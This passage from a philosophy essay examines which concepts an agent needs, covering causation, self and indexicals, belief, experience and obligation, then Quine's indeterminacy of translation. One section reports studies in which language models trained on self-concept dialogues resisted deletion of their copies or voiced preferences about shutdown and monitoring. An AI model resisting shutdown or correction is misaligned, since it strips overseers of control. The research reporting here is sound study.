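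The agent might also represent that the lamp warms the room and that the door lets in the cat without representing these as two cases of the same relation. To meet Evans's generality constraint, it would have to be able to recombine the parts, and so consider whether the door warms the room. The changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem don't test for this, because they never add a new causal link between variables. A better test would be to tell the agent that from tomorrow, closing the door will turn on the lamp. If it worked out at once that closing the door would warm the room, and did equally well with other new links, it would be hard to deny that it had a general concept of one thing affecting another.

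A further gap is that the investigator chooses the variables. Someone who divides the robot's world into lamps and doors will recover causal relations between lamps and doors, even if the robot has no such categories. The results could therefore support the claim that capable agents need CAUSE without supporting the claim that they need OBJECT.

### Kant's conclusion and the theorems

Kant's conclusion is much stronger than that of the theorems. He argued that a thinker must *apply* the concept CAUSE to every change, and that it could not otherwise experience one event as following another. The theorems concern only the variables that affect the agent's success, and they allow causes that merely make their effects more likely. Kant held that an effect follows its cause according to a rule.

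On the other hand, the theorems avoid Körner's objection that a philosopher can never rule out rival sets of concepts, because they cover every agent that performs well enough, whatever its inner workings. But they can be this general only because they leave those workings open, and someone who asks about an agent's concepts wants to know about them. The theorems also avoid Stroud's objection, since the recovered model is approximately *true* of the environment and not just something the agent must believe. However, they assume that the agent succeeds in that environment, which a sceptic wouldn't grant.

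Many agents fall outside both theorems. An agent that guesses the temperature from the lamp will do equally well whether the lamp is a heater or an indicator, as long as nobody interferes with the lamp. The theorems also don't cover an agent whose best choice never depends on how its environment works. The theorem about goals also leaves out agents that only have to achieve immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities in its environment. The theorem of Richens and Everitt covers agents that make a single decision for an immediate payoff, but only if they do well under a wide range of changes to their environment.

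Neither theorem gives any reason to think the feature-mapper needs a causal model, because it dodges balls by looking one moment ahead and has to cope with only one room. It may have part of one anyway, if its rule for predicting the next moment takes its own movements into account. The theorems also don't cover a chess program, whose rules never change and whose only goal is to win. Most chess programs can work out what each legal move would lead to, but that is because their designers built in the rules.

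## Agents without concepts of self, mind or obligation

An agent can know that flipping a switch would warm the room and still not flip it. To act on this knowledge, it also seems to need to know that it is the one standing next to the switch, which would require the concept SELF. If there are people in the room, the agent may have to predict what they will do, and people predict one another largely by thinking about each other's beliefs. The agent also has to choose an action, which for a person can involve asking what she ought to do.

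### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and he finally realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

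"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, or when or where. Perry argued that no other expression could replace it in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains this only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief contains the indexical again. A description wouldn't work either, because even if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even have fitted him, since he could have shaved and gone to a different store and forgotten both, but he would still have been right that he was making a mess. "Now" works in a similar way. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up when he comes to believe that it starts now.

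In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. If this is possible, each lacks some knowledge even though he knows everything about what the world is like. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A person who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does.

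On Lewis's account, every belief is about the believer because she ascribes a property to herself, but no part of that property stands for her. Perry similarly distinguished what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Both accounts leave room for an agent that has first-person beliefs but no concept of itself that it could combine with its other concepts.

### Can an agent act without the first person?

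In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever deny that action requires first-person thoughts. They defend this in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) with the case of François, who is about to be shot. He ducks under the table because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. They see no need to add that he believes "I am François".

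They explain the shopper's case with a familiar fact about names and descriptions. A reader who wants to meet George Orwell may ignore Eric Blair at the next table until she learns that Blair is Orwell, but nobody concludes from this that action requires the name "Orwell". According to Tomis Kapitan's review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their book treats the two gods as another puzzle of this kind.

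José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have all the beliefs and desires in the impersonal explanation of his ducking and still not duck, because he might think he isn't François. This shows that the explanation is incomplete only if a complete one must rule out everything that could have stopped him. Ofra Magidor points out that physical limits can also make people with the same beliefs act differently, and nobody thinks an explanation of ducking must include the belief that one isn't paralysed.

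A harder problem is that other people can share François's beliefs but act differently. Anais also believes that François is about to be shot and wants to prevent it, but she runs for help. Cappelen and Dever suggested that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and that an intention leads to action when it matches one of them. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reports two objections. Dilip Ninan replies that Anais and François can both duck, so the inventory doesn't explain why only François does. Stephan Torre supposes that Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. She presumably wouldn't use the power, so having an action available isn't enough to make an agent perform it.

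Cappelen and Dever answer that the inventory was meant to show only one way action could work. They describe several others, including one involving a robot called Robbie. Robbie uses cameras and satellite signals to build a map with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. The map shows Robbie as one object among many, labelled R. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R and runs motions that bring R and the book together. The designers then add target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world match them. Cappelen and Dever argue that Robbie pursues goals without knowing which object on the map it is.

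A sceptic will say that R is no ordinary label, because if someone secretly swapped it with another robot's label, Robbie would reach for books from the wrong place. Ruth Millikan allowed for labels like this in a 1990 paper, which she later expanded as *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021). She called a name for someone whose body the thinker knows how to move directly an "active self-name". In her view it isn't an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context in which someone uses it. Whatever we call R, it plays one part of the role that SELF plays for people, which is to link what the robot represents about an object to that object's movements. It doesn't give the robot any way to wonder who it is.

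Kapitan thinks that deliberation requires more. When Margo decides between tennis and a walk and chooses tennis, she intends her own playing of tennis. It would be odd for her to intend to perform somebody else's action. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the content of her intention could simply be *to play tennis*, with no subject. An agent that only chooses among its own actions doesn't have to represent them as its own. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant.

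### A controller and a thousand copies

Suppose a program in a farm office directs forty robots. It keeps a map of the fields and sends messages such as "the robot at gate 12, turn left". Each robot compares the location in the message with its own satellite position and obeys if they match. When one robot leaves a trail of spilt fertiliser, the program follows the trail on its map and tells the robot at the end to stop. The program can't make the shopper's mistake, because it isn't one of the robots.

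Someone who agrees with Perry can say that first-person thought has only moved from the program to the robots, since each robot has to work out whether a message is for it. Cappelen and Dever would call this the fallacy of overrepresentation. To catch a high ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain rate of change stays constant, but he needs no beliefs about rates of change. Similarly, a robot can compare two numbers without having a belief about itself. The program could even protect its own computer without the concept SELF. If it has learned that no robot receives orders when the computer in the office is off, it has a reason to keep that computer running, even if it doesn't represent the computer as itself.

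Two such programs could be in the position of Lewis's gods. One runs in the east office and one in the west, both have the full map, and neither knows which it is. If each can reach only its own robots, it can send orders to all the robots without knowing which program it is, and only its own will receive them. Their ignorance would matter if they had to divide the work, for example under a rule that the east program deals with spills on the shared road. Each would then need some way to tell which program it was, unless an engineer had built the division into the machines.

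NOW may be harder to remove than SELF. Daniel Morgan argues that Bermúdez's argument fails for "I" but that a parallel argument succeeds for "now". He reasons that no thought without an indexical could play the role of the thought that noon has come. In the farm program, a clock plays this role by triggering the order at noon. Whether that counts as a thought about the present is the same dispute as the one about the robots' positions.

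Language models raise a different difficulty, because one model usually runs as many copies at once. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists things that such a system's "I" could refer to, including the trained network, all the copies running at one time and the copy serving a single user. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

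Suppose a thousand copies of an agent are editing files, and a shared log reports that copy 417 is corrupting them. If copy 417 doesn't know its number, it might go looking for the culprit and corrupt more files as it searches. The engineers could tell every copy its number, or have a supervising program stop copy 417. So a copy needs to know which one it is when the right action depends on that and nothing outside the copy handles the problem.

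What counts as the same self is also easier to change in these systems than in people. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models (ones whose weights, the numbers set by training, are public) on short dialogues about what the model is. Each version of the dialogues identified the model with one thing: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself. Before the training, fewer than 1 per cent of responses were yes. Afterwards, the figure was 70 per cent for models trained to identify with their weights, 80 per cent for goals, 83 per cent for preferences and zero for the running process.

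The training also changed the models' choices. Those that identified with their weights became much more likely to reject a proposal to delete every copy of them. But they agreed to their own shutdown in 74 per cent of cases if an identical deployment would take over, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained models. These were choices in written scenarios, and all the models had learned the word "I" from people. The result still suggests that the human concept SELF combines several things that can be separated. A person has one body, one stream of memories and one set of aims, which normally stay together. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of an AI system negotiating with someone who can roll the conversation back. If the system pushes back, that person can use what they learned against an earlier version that has no memory of the exchange.

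Some language models also have something a little like Robbie's R. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 25 open-weight models in which the same text appeared in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's message or a system message, which usually carries the operator's instructions. In 13 models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from the others. Seven of those 13 could also recognise the message as their own, and none of the other 12 could. When Li and colleagues replaced a small part of the representation that carried this distinction, every model they edited stopped recognising its own message.

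The other six models had the mark but couldn't use it to identify who wrote the message, so they probably had no concept of their own authorship. The mark also shows only a message's role in the conversation, and text in the model's role could have come from anywhere, including another copy of the model.

### Predicting others without the concept of belief

In a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, children heard about a boy called Maxi who leaves his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. Most of the youngest children said Maxi would look for the chocolate where it really was. Older children more often predicted that he would look where he had left it, which seems to require thinking about what Maxi believes.

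An agent could make the right prediction from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which doesn't mention belief. Daniel Povinelli has argued that chimpanzees may rely on rules of this sort. But this rule fails if Maxi's sister tells him about the move, or if he sees chocolate on the other cupboard's handle and works it out. The agent would need a new rule for each case. It could save a lot of effort by using a single variable that depends on everything Maxi has seen, heard or inferred, and that predicts where he will look, what he will say and what will surprise him. The agent would then have something very close to BELIEF, and Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal that used a variable like this would be reading minds.

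An agent with enough computing power might be able to predict people without the concept BELIEF. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered some shares, without knowing that he was buying anything. Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern, since many other movements would have placed the same order. But missing the pattern wouldn't make their predictions any worse. Limited agents have a good reason to use BELIEF because it saves them effort, but this doesn't show that every thinker must have it.

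Some agents don't need to predict their opponents. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that plays a two-player form of poker almost perfectly. It bluffs, which for a human player means trying to make someone believe something false. Cepheus looks up its situation in a huge table that gives the probability of each action. Its strategy can hardly lose in the long run whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter what the opponent believes. An agent that had to cooperate with a stranger would have no such guarantee, because the best action would often depend on what the stranger expected.

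### The concept of experience

An agent can think about what people believe without thinking about what anything feels like to them. EXPERIENCE is the concept of how things feel or seem from the inside, as when a burn hurts. Agents can distinguish how things look from how they are without this concept, although their need to do so is one reason to think they require it. If a robot's lens is dirty, a white wall looks grey, and a robot that couldn't represent this might repaint the wall. To represent it, the robot needs only the concept of a sensor reading, which doesn't involve how anything feels.

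David Chalmers used the name "the hard problem" for the problem of explaining why physical processes in the brain come with experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he asked why people *say* that there is a hard problem. Saying and judging are things people do, so it should be possible to explain them by processes in the brain without assuming that experience exists. For example, the brain may use a simplified model of its own workings. When someone sees red, this model includes the redness but not the cells that detected it, so redness seems to her a simple quality that no mechanism could explain.

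Illusionists such as Keith Frankish think an explanation of this kind could show that experience, as people conceive of it, is an illusion. Chalmers believes that experience is real and that the hard problem would remain. On either view, an agent with a different model of itself might never acquire the concept of experience. A robot that could follow every step from its camera to the judgement "red" might find nothing puzzling about red, even if it reasoned very well about everything else.

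In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a direct test for the concept of consciousness. The examiners keep an AI system away from what people have written about consciousness, so that it can't repeat it. They then ask increasingly difficult questions to find out whether the system thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, whether it can make sense of minds swapping bodies or life after death, and whether it can discuss the hard problem of consciousness. The best evidence would be a system that invented such ideas without prompting. Schneider and Turner treat passing as evidence of consciousness but don't treat failing as evidence against it, since babies would fail too.

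This test won't work on ordinary language models, because the text they learn from is full of talk about feelings. Hao and Ho cite work in which models trained only to claim that they were conscious then expressed preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring. Preparing training text without such talk would be hard, since novels and medical notes describe pain. A system that had never read about pain also might not understand the questions.

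David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". People want a special test because they suspect that a machine could behave intelligently without being conscious, perhaps because it has the wrong kind of internal structure. The same suspicion gives them reason to doubt a machine that passes. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue, for instance, will conclude that a silicon system developed the concept without having any experiences. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the test progress, since it could, perhaps alongside other tests, persuade theorists whose views fit it. The meta-problem strengthens their objection, because if a simplified self-model explains why people talk about experience, it could explain why a machine does too. Li and colleagues leave experience out of their study of the self because outsiders have no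 accepted way to test for it.

Suppose a very capable system failed the test by never developing the concept EXPERIENCE. It might still have experiences that its model of itself left out, just as a dog can be in pain though it presumably lacks the concept. The failure would be evidence that the system had no experiences only if we had reason to think that such a reflective system would notice any it had. But it would be good evidence that an agent can think well about many things without this concept. The test may therefore provide better evidence about whether EXPERIENCE is a core concept than about whether a machine is conscious.

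### Does agency require the concept of obligation?

Christine Korsgaard argues that anything that acts is subject to norms. A woman who feels an urge to hit someone can stop and ask whether to do it. To decide, she has to treat something as a reason, and a reason in this case is also a reason in similar cases, so she commits herself to a principle. Korsgaard thinks that if the strongest urge always determined what the woman did, the urges would be moving her and she wouldn't be acting at all. Principles of practical reason are standards for every action, much as keeping out the weather is a standard for every house.

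In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch replied that this gives nobody a reason to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but without the aim that supposedly comes with agency. If we tell her she isn't really acting, she can say she is happy to "shmact". Defenders of Korsgaard's approach answer that nobody can step outside agency to ask whether to be an agent, because asking for reasons is already something agents do. Enoch responds that someone who can't stop playing a game may still have no reason to care about winning it.

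People can't escape agency, but this matters less for machines, because engineers can choose what to build. Many artificial agents that pursue goals are probably shmagents by Korsgaard's standard. She could accept this and say that her argument covers only agents in her demanding sense. Even then, the argument doesn't quite show that those agents need the concept OUGHT, because a standard can apply to something that has no concept of it, as the standard for houses applies to houses.

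An agent could also have a concept that plays the same role as OUGHT in its decisions but applies to different acts. Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks what would follow if such concepts were possible. For example, people might use "ought*" when they decide, advise and blame one another, and say that a person ought* to break a promise whenever it is inconvenient. They may agree that she ought to keep it, but this influences them no more than what we ought* to do influences us. Hofweber's Ann couldn't rationally switch from one concept to the other. Eklund asks whether anything makes one of them the right concept to act on. Asking which one we ought to use doesn't settle this, because that question already uses our concept.

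Eklund considers whether a concept's role in guiding action determines which acts it applies to. If so, these people have the concept OUGHT and are wrong about promises. Otherwise, an artificial agent could make no mistake about what it ought* to do and still do many things it ought not to do.

A system that maximises reward may not need the concept OUGHT. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers. It tracks the average reward from each and usually pulls the one with the higher average, but occasionally pulls one at random to check the other. The averages guide what the program does, as OUGHT guides people. But the program can't use them to judge what another player should do, and when it pulls the worse lever at random, it doesn't represent this as a mistake. It would therefore fail Evans's generality constraint.

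A more capable system that worked among people would have to know about their rules, but it might treat them only as predictions. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested in 1897 that to understand the law, we should look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. A system that took this view would need CAUSE to foresee penalties, and perhaps BELIEF to work out whether anyone would find out. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1961 that Holmes's approach leaves out people who treat a rule as a reason, and who criticise themselves for breaking it even when they face no punishment. A system that ignored this attitude to rules would often predict people badly. It could correct the mistake by representing which rules people regard as binding, without regarding any as binding on itself.

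## Quine on translating an unknown language

The feature-mapper's designers had described how it works, so it was easy to say that it lacks OBJECT. But someone who meets an unfamiliar agent may have only its behaviour to go on. W. V. Quine thought that behaviour could never settle which objects the speakers of an unknown language talk about, or even whether they talk about objects. He also thought that there was no fact beyond behaviour that would settle these questions.

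In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met. The language has no known relatives, and there is no interpreter. The linguist must work it out solely by observing what the speakers say and do and what happens around them. Quine called this task radical translation.

### From "gavagai" to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Look, a rabbit", as a guess. To test it, he has to put sentences to speakers in many situations and see whether they agree. Just waiting for more remarks is a poor test, because people make only one remark at a time. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". When someone says the one for "Rabbit", the linguist can't tell whether they would also have accepted the one for "Animal".

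The linguist must recognise "yes" and "no", and gestures are a poor guide because they differ from place to place. Suppose people answer his questions with "evet" or "yok". He can repeat a speaker's own remark back to her, and whichever word she usually answers with is probably "yes". He can also reply to what people tell him with each word and see which leaves them calmer. If his later work goes badly, he can revise his guess.

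The linguist must also check that the sight of the rabbit prompts the "yes". A speaker who knows that her neighbour is out tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence that reports it, whatever is in front of her. So he asks "Gavagai?" when no rabbit is in sight, and asks again when one appears. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the sight of the rabbit probably prompted the change.

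Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as all the stimulations that would prompt her to assent to it, paired with all those that would prompt her to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of activity at the senses, such as the light that reaches her eyes over a few seconds. Quine chose stimulations instead of rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match if they have the same stimulus meaning. In practice the match is rough because, for example, a speaker who recognises a fly that lives only near rabbits may assent to "Gavagai" when the linguist has seen only a fly.

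The linguist does best to start with observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which everyone who speaks the language and witnesses the occasion would agree at once. Quine later saw a problem with comparing stimulations across people, since the linguist and the speaker share no nerve endings. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1990) gave up the comparison and said that the linguist relies on empathy, imagining what he would say if he stood where the speaker is.

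The linguist can also identify some logical words from patterns of assent. An expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent, and dissent into assent. An expression means "and" if people accept the combined sentence exactly when they accept both parts. So the linguist could never discover that his hosts accept a plain contradiction, because if they seemed to, he would conclude that he had mistranslated "and" or "not". He would therefore take Frege's illogical beings for people with an unusual vocabulary.

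Most sentences are harder to translate, because what people say usually has little to do with what is in front of them. The linguist divides the sentences into recurring pieces and guesses which English words or constructions, such as "the", "same" and the plural ending, correspond to them. Quine called these guesses *analytical hypotheses*. They let the linguist translate any number of sentences he has never heard. He can check them by seeing whether conversation goes smoothly, but Quine thought a very different set of guesses could pass the same check.

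### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The linguist can be fairly confident that the whole sentence "Gavagai" means "Look, a rabbit", but this doesn't tell him what the *word* "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as ears and feet still on the animal), or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

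To test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the word means "rabbit part", the answer should be "no". But he has to ask in the speakers' language, so he must first decide which of their expressions means "is the same as". Suppose he chooses "tama". The speakers agree that the gavagai at the ear tama the gavagai at the foot, but when he points to two different animals, they deny that one gavagai tama the other. They also have a phrase that he translates as "two gavagai", which they use only when there are two animals.

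| "Gavagai" | "This gavagai tama that one" | "Two gavagai" |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | this rabbit is the same as that one | two rabbits |
| undetached rabbit part | this part belongs to the same animal as that one | parts of two different animals |
| rabbit stage | this stage belongs to the same animal's life as that one | stages of two different animals |

Every row fits everything the speakers have said. The linguist has to translate any further question he asks too, and Quine held that the linguist could always adjust the translations of other expressions to preserve the fit. Quine admitted that he couldn't produce two complete rival translations of a real language. Translating an unknown language from scratch is a huge task, and nobody is likely to do it twice for the same language.

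### Exchanging three objects

The translation into rabbit parts needs special adjustments to "same" and to the plural, but Quine had a more general argument that doesn't. A *proxy function* pairs each thing with a stand-in, or proxy, that no other thing has. We can then let each name refer to the proxy of the thing it used to refer to, and each predicate apply to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

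Suppose a world contains only a cat, a ball and a door, named "Cat", "Ball" and "Door". The ball is the only red thing. The cat is chasing the ball, and nothing else is chasing anything. Let the cat's proxy be the ball, the ball's proxy be the door, and the door's proxy be the cat.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | the cat | the ball |
| "Ball" | the ball | the door |
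| "Door" | the door | the cat |
| "is red" | applies to the ball | applies to the door |
| "chases" | relates the cat to the ball | relates the ball to the door |

"Ball is red" is still true, because "Ball" now refers to the door and "is red" now applies to the door. "Cat is red" is still false, because "Cat" now refers to the ball, and "is red" no longer applies to the ball. "Door is red" is also false, because "Door" now refers to the cat, and "is red" doesn't apply to the cat. "Cat chases Ball" is true because "chases" now relates the ball to the door. "Ball chases Cat" is false because "chases" doesn't relate the door to the ball.

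There are twelve simple sentences of this kind, three with "is red" and nine with "chases". The other seven are all false, and they stay false. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Something red is being chased" also stays true, though now because of the door instead of the ball. "Is the same as" needs no adjustment, because different things have different proxies.

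On the new interpretation, "is red" means "is the proxy of a red thing", so it can be true of the door even though the door isn't red. If someone painted the cat red, "Cat is red" would become true on both interpretations, because the ball would then be the proxy of a red thing. A speaker would use each sentence in exactly the same circumstances whichever interpretation was right, so we couldn't tell which was right by watching her.

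The same method works with more than three things. Quine suggested that "Tabitha", the name of a cat, could refer to everything in the universe except the cat, as long as we reinterpreted all the other words for bodies to match. The argument applies to familiar languages too, including English, and Richard (2020) illustrates it with the German words for cats and dogs. Quine's advice was to take one's own language at face value, so that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, whatever they are.

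### Words, sentences and theories

In the examples so far, a change in what one word refers to cancels a change in another, often within the same sentence. The sentence "Gavagai" still means that there is a rabbit. This is the indeterminacy of reference, which Quine considered trivial and indisputable. He made a separate, more controversial claim about whole sentences.

Henri Poincaré compared two theories of space. In one, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move, while in the other, space is a finite sphere in which all bodies shrink as they move away from the centre. Measuring rods shrink too, so no measurement could show which theory is correct. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. One of the theories might still be true and the other false, and Quine was prepared to believe that reality goes beyond what people can find out.

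Suppose that the linguist's hosts have their own physics. One set of analytical hypotheses translates one of their sentences as "Space is infinite", and another translates it as "Space is finite". These translations contradict each other, but both sets fit everything the hosts would ever say, only because they also translate the words for length and distance differently, and the resulting differences in how *other* sentences are translated make up for the contradiction. This would be a case of the indeterminacy of translation. Quine cited an artificial example based on geometry, but thought that nobody could give a real one.

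When evidence underdetermines which of two theories is true, there may still be a fact that no one can discover. In *Word and Object*, Quine thought that translation was different because there was not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He held that the only facts about meaning are speakers' dispositions to behave, and rival translations can fit all of those dispositions.

### What an agent's behaviour can show

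People find it hard to imagine speakers who don't talk about objects. In "Speaking of Objects", Quine explained this by saying that "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" in order to understand it at all (quoted in Davidson 1974, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*). His explanation doesn't assume that everyone must think in terms of objects. If Quine is right, a translator who reports that a remote people talk about objects may only be reporting her own habits.

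The same would be true of artificial agents. Suppose the feature-mapper beeps whenever one patch of squares is both red and solid. An investigator could translate the beep as "There's a red ball". When two red balls meet and roll apart, the robot never signals which is which, but English speakers often don't say which is which either. If she found that the robot could never go back to the ball it touched first, she could explain this as a bad memory. So its behaviour wouldn't show that it lacks the concept OBJECT.

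Behaviour also couldn't show that an agent has the concept. Another robot might always return to the right ball and answer correctly when asked whether this ball is the one from before. An investigator who doubted that it thought about lasting things could still translate its word for balls as "ball stage" and its word for "same" as "belonging to the same series". Or she could translate everything it said into Quine's predicate functor logic, which has no names or variables.

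Even if Quine is right, we can still learn a good deal from an agent's behaviour. He accepted that there are facts about the situations in which people assent to whole sentences. He mentions islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept in the presence of either a half-brother or a pelican, and English speakers have no such sentence. Quine took this to be a real cultural difference, whatever the best translation is. Similarly, it is a fact that the second robot can find the ball it touched first and the feature-mapper can't. On the ability account of concepts, facts like this are most of what matters, and the rival translations may only be different descriptions of the same ability.

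Quine also explained why thinking about objects is useful. To think that a cat that sickens after eating a spoiled fish will avoid fish afterwards, someone has to attribute the eating, the sickness and the avoidance to the same cat. A robot that predicted this correctly, for whichever cat had eaten the fish, would need some way to connect the three. Every adequate translation of its signals would have to include an expression that connected them, though one translator might say that the expression stood for a cat and another that it stood for a series of cat stages.

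Quine suggested that one sign that a thinker fully treats bodies as lasting is that she can wonder whether this is the same ball as before or another just like it, even if she never finds out. To decide whether the penny in his pocket was there last week, he would have had to reconstruct where he had been, what he had worn and what he had spent. Infants expect a ball that rolls behind a screen to come out on the other side, but in his view they may only be expecting something present to continue. The feature-mapper seems to lack the ability to ask whether something is the same object as before, but by Quine's own argument, a question is about *sameness* only according to some translation.

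In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine allowed that some languages may be so unlike English that any translation of "there is" would be too far-fetched to accept. He thought a translator would then have no warrant for supposing that the speakers had any view about what objects there are, even an unknown one. An investigator could apply this to an artificial agent by asking how contorted her translation would have to be to mention objects. The answer would give her a reason to prefer one translation to another, though for Quine it would not reveal a fact about what the agent really meant.

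### Can anything narrow the choice?

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 that the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts looks free only because we consider "gavagai" on its own. Suppose speakers say "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the tail would be a white gavagai, so they should accept "white gavagai" in both cases. A translator could avoid this problem by taking "white" to mean "belonging to a white animal". But the speakers may also say that the brown rabbit has a white tail, and "white" can't mean "belonging to a white animal" in that sentence.

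Quine said that a translator may translate a word differently in different contexts, so he could allow "white" to have one meaning before "gavagai" and another before "tail". Evans wanted a theory of meaning to explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard before, not just to match sentences, and he saw no reason to give "white" two meanings if one is enough. This is a good argument against taking "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts. It also relies on something Quine accepted, that a language must have been simple enough for its speakers to learn.

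It is less clear that Evans's argument rules out rabbit stages. Some philosophers, including Theodore Sider, think ordinary English nouns apply to stages. On this view, "that rabbit was white" is true of the present stage if an earlier stage of the same animal was white. The argument doesn't affect proxy functions. If a rabbit is white, its proxy is both the proxy of a white thing and the proxy of a rabbit, so "white" can have the same meaning with every noun.

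David Lewis had a different way to rule out proxies. In the 1980s he argued that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really resemble each other. Being a rabbit is much more natural than being the whole universe apart from a rabbit. Lewis thought that if two interpretations fit what speakers say equally well, the one that gives their words more natural meanings is correct.

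Quine noticed that linguists prefer to assign short words to whole, conspicuous things. If one expression is short and another long, they translate the short one as "rabbit" and the long one as "rabbit part". Quine accepted this as a working rule, as long as nobody mistook it for a law about how people speak. He could have said the same about a rule that favors natural properties. Lewis would answer that such a rule helps determine what a word means, even if nobody translates it. More observation of speakers couldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept all the same observations.

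Even if Lewis is right, his view might not show whether an unfamiliar agent has OBJECT. A ball is a much better candidate for what a robot's signal means than the universe apart from the ball, but it isn't obviously better than a moving patch of redness and solidity. Physicists describe much of the world in terms of fields, which have a value at every place, and such descriptions are more like the feature-mapper's list than like talk of balls.

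### Is it only underdetermination?

Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine had merely rediscovered underdetermination, the fact that every scientific theory goes beyond the evidence for it. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about particles. If the linguist chooses the simplest theory that fits what he has heard, he is doing what any scientist does, and his theory may be true.

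In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine insisted that translation would remain indeterminate even after we had settled every question in physics, however arbitrarily. Suppose we have done so and decided that space is infinite. We still have two translations of the hosts' sentence, one on which they agree with us and one on which they don't. According to Quine, nothing in our physics would determine which to choose.

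Chomsky could reply that a complete account of the world would include the speakers' brains, and that facts about their brains might favour one translation. Quine discussed a similar suggestion about bilingual people, whose nervous systems might pair the sentences of one language with those of the other. He accepted this possibility, but argued that a second bilingual could have a different pairing and still speak each language in exactly the same way. Chomsky could agree and say that the two people mean different things. Quine would see no difference in meaning between people who differed only in how they would translate.

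Quine argued that brains couldn't settle the matter. Everyone learns a language by observing what other people say and do, and by having them correct her attempts, so he thought that meaning can't contain anything that observable behaviour leaves out. This is the weakest part of his case. If children are born with structure that guides how they learn a language, as Chomsky holds, they may all interpret words in the same way, even though the behaviour they observed fits other interpretations equally well.

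An artificial agent also brings some structure to its learning, and its engineers can inspect that structure. If Quine is right, inspecting it would give them no new facts about what the agent's signals mean, but if Chomsky is right, it might show whether the agent has the concept OBJECT. For that, the engineers would need to tell what the agent's internal states stand for without facing the same choice of translations again.

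## Davidson's argument against untranslatable conceptual schemes

Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, asked whether a language could be impossible to translate because its speakers' concepts were too different from ours. In his 1973 address "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", he argued that we can't make sense of this possibility.

Davidson was suspicious of the usual examples of untranslatable schemes. Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists working in different traditions "live in different worlds", but he described the older worlds well in modern terms. Davidson also questioned the common comparison of conceptual schemes to points of view. We can understand how two points of view differ only if we can place both on one map, and he thought that being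 able to do so makes the difference less dramatic than it sounded.

### Schemes and languages

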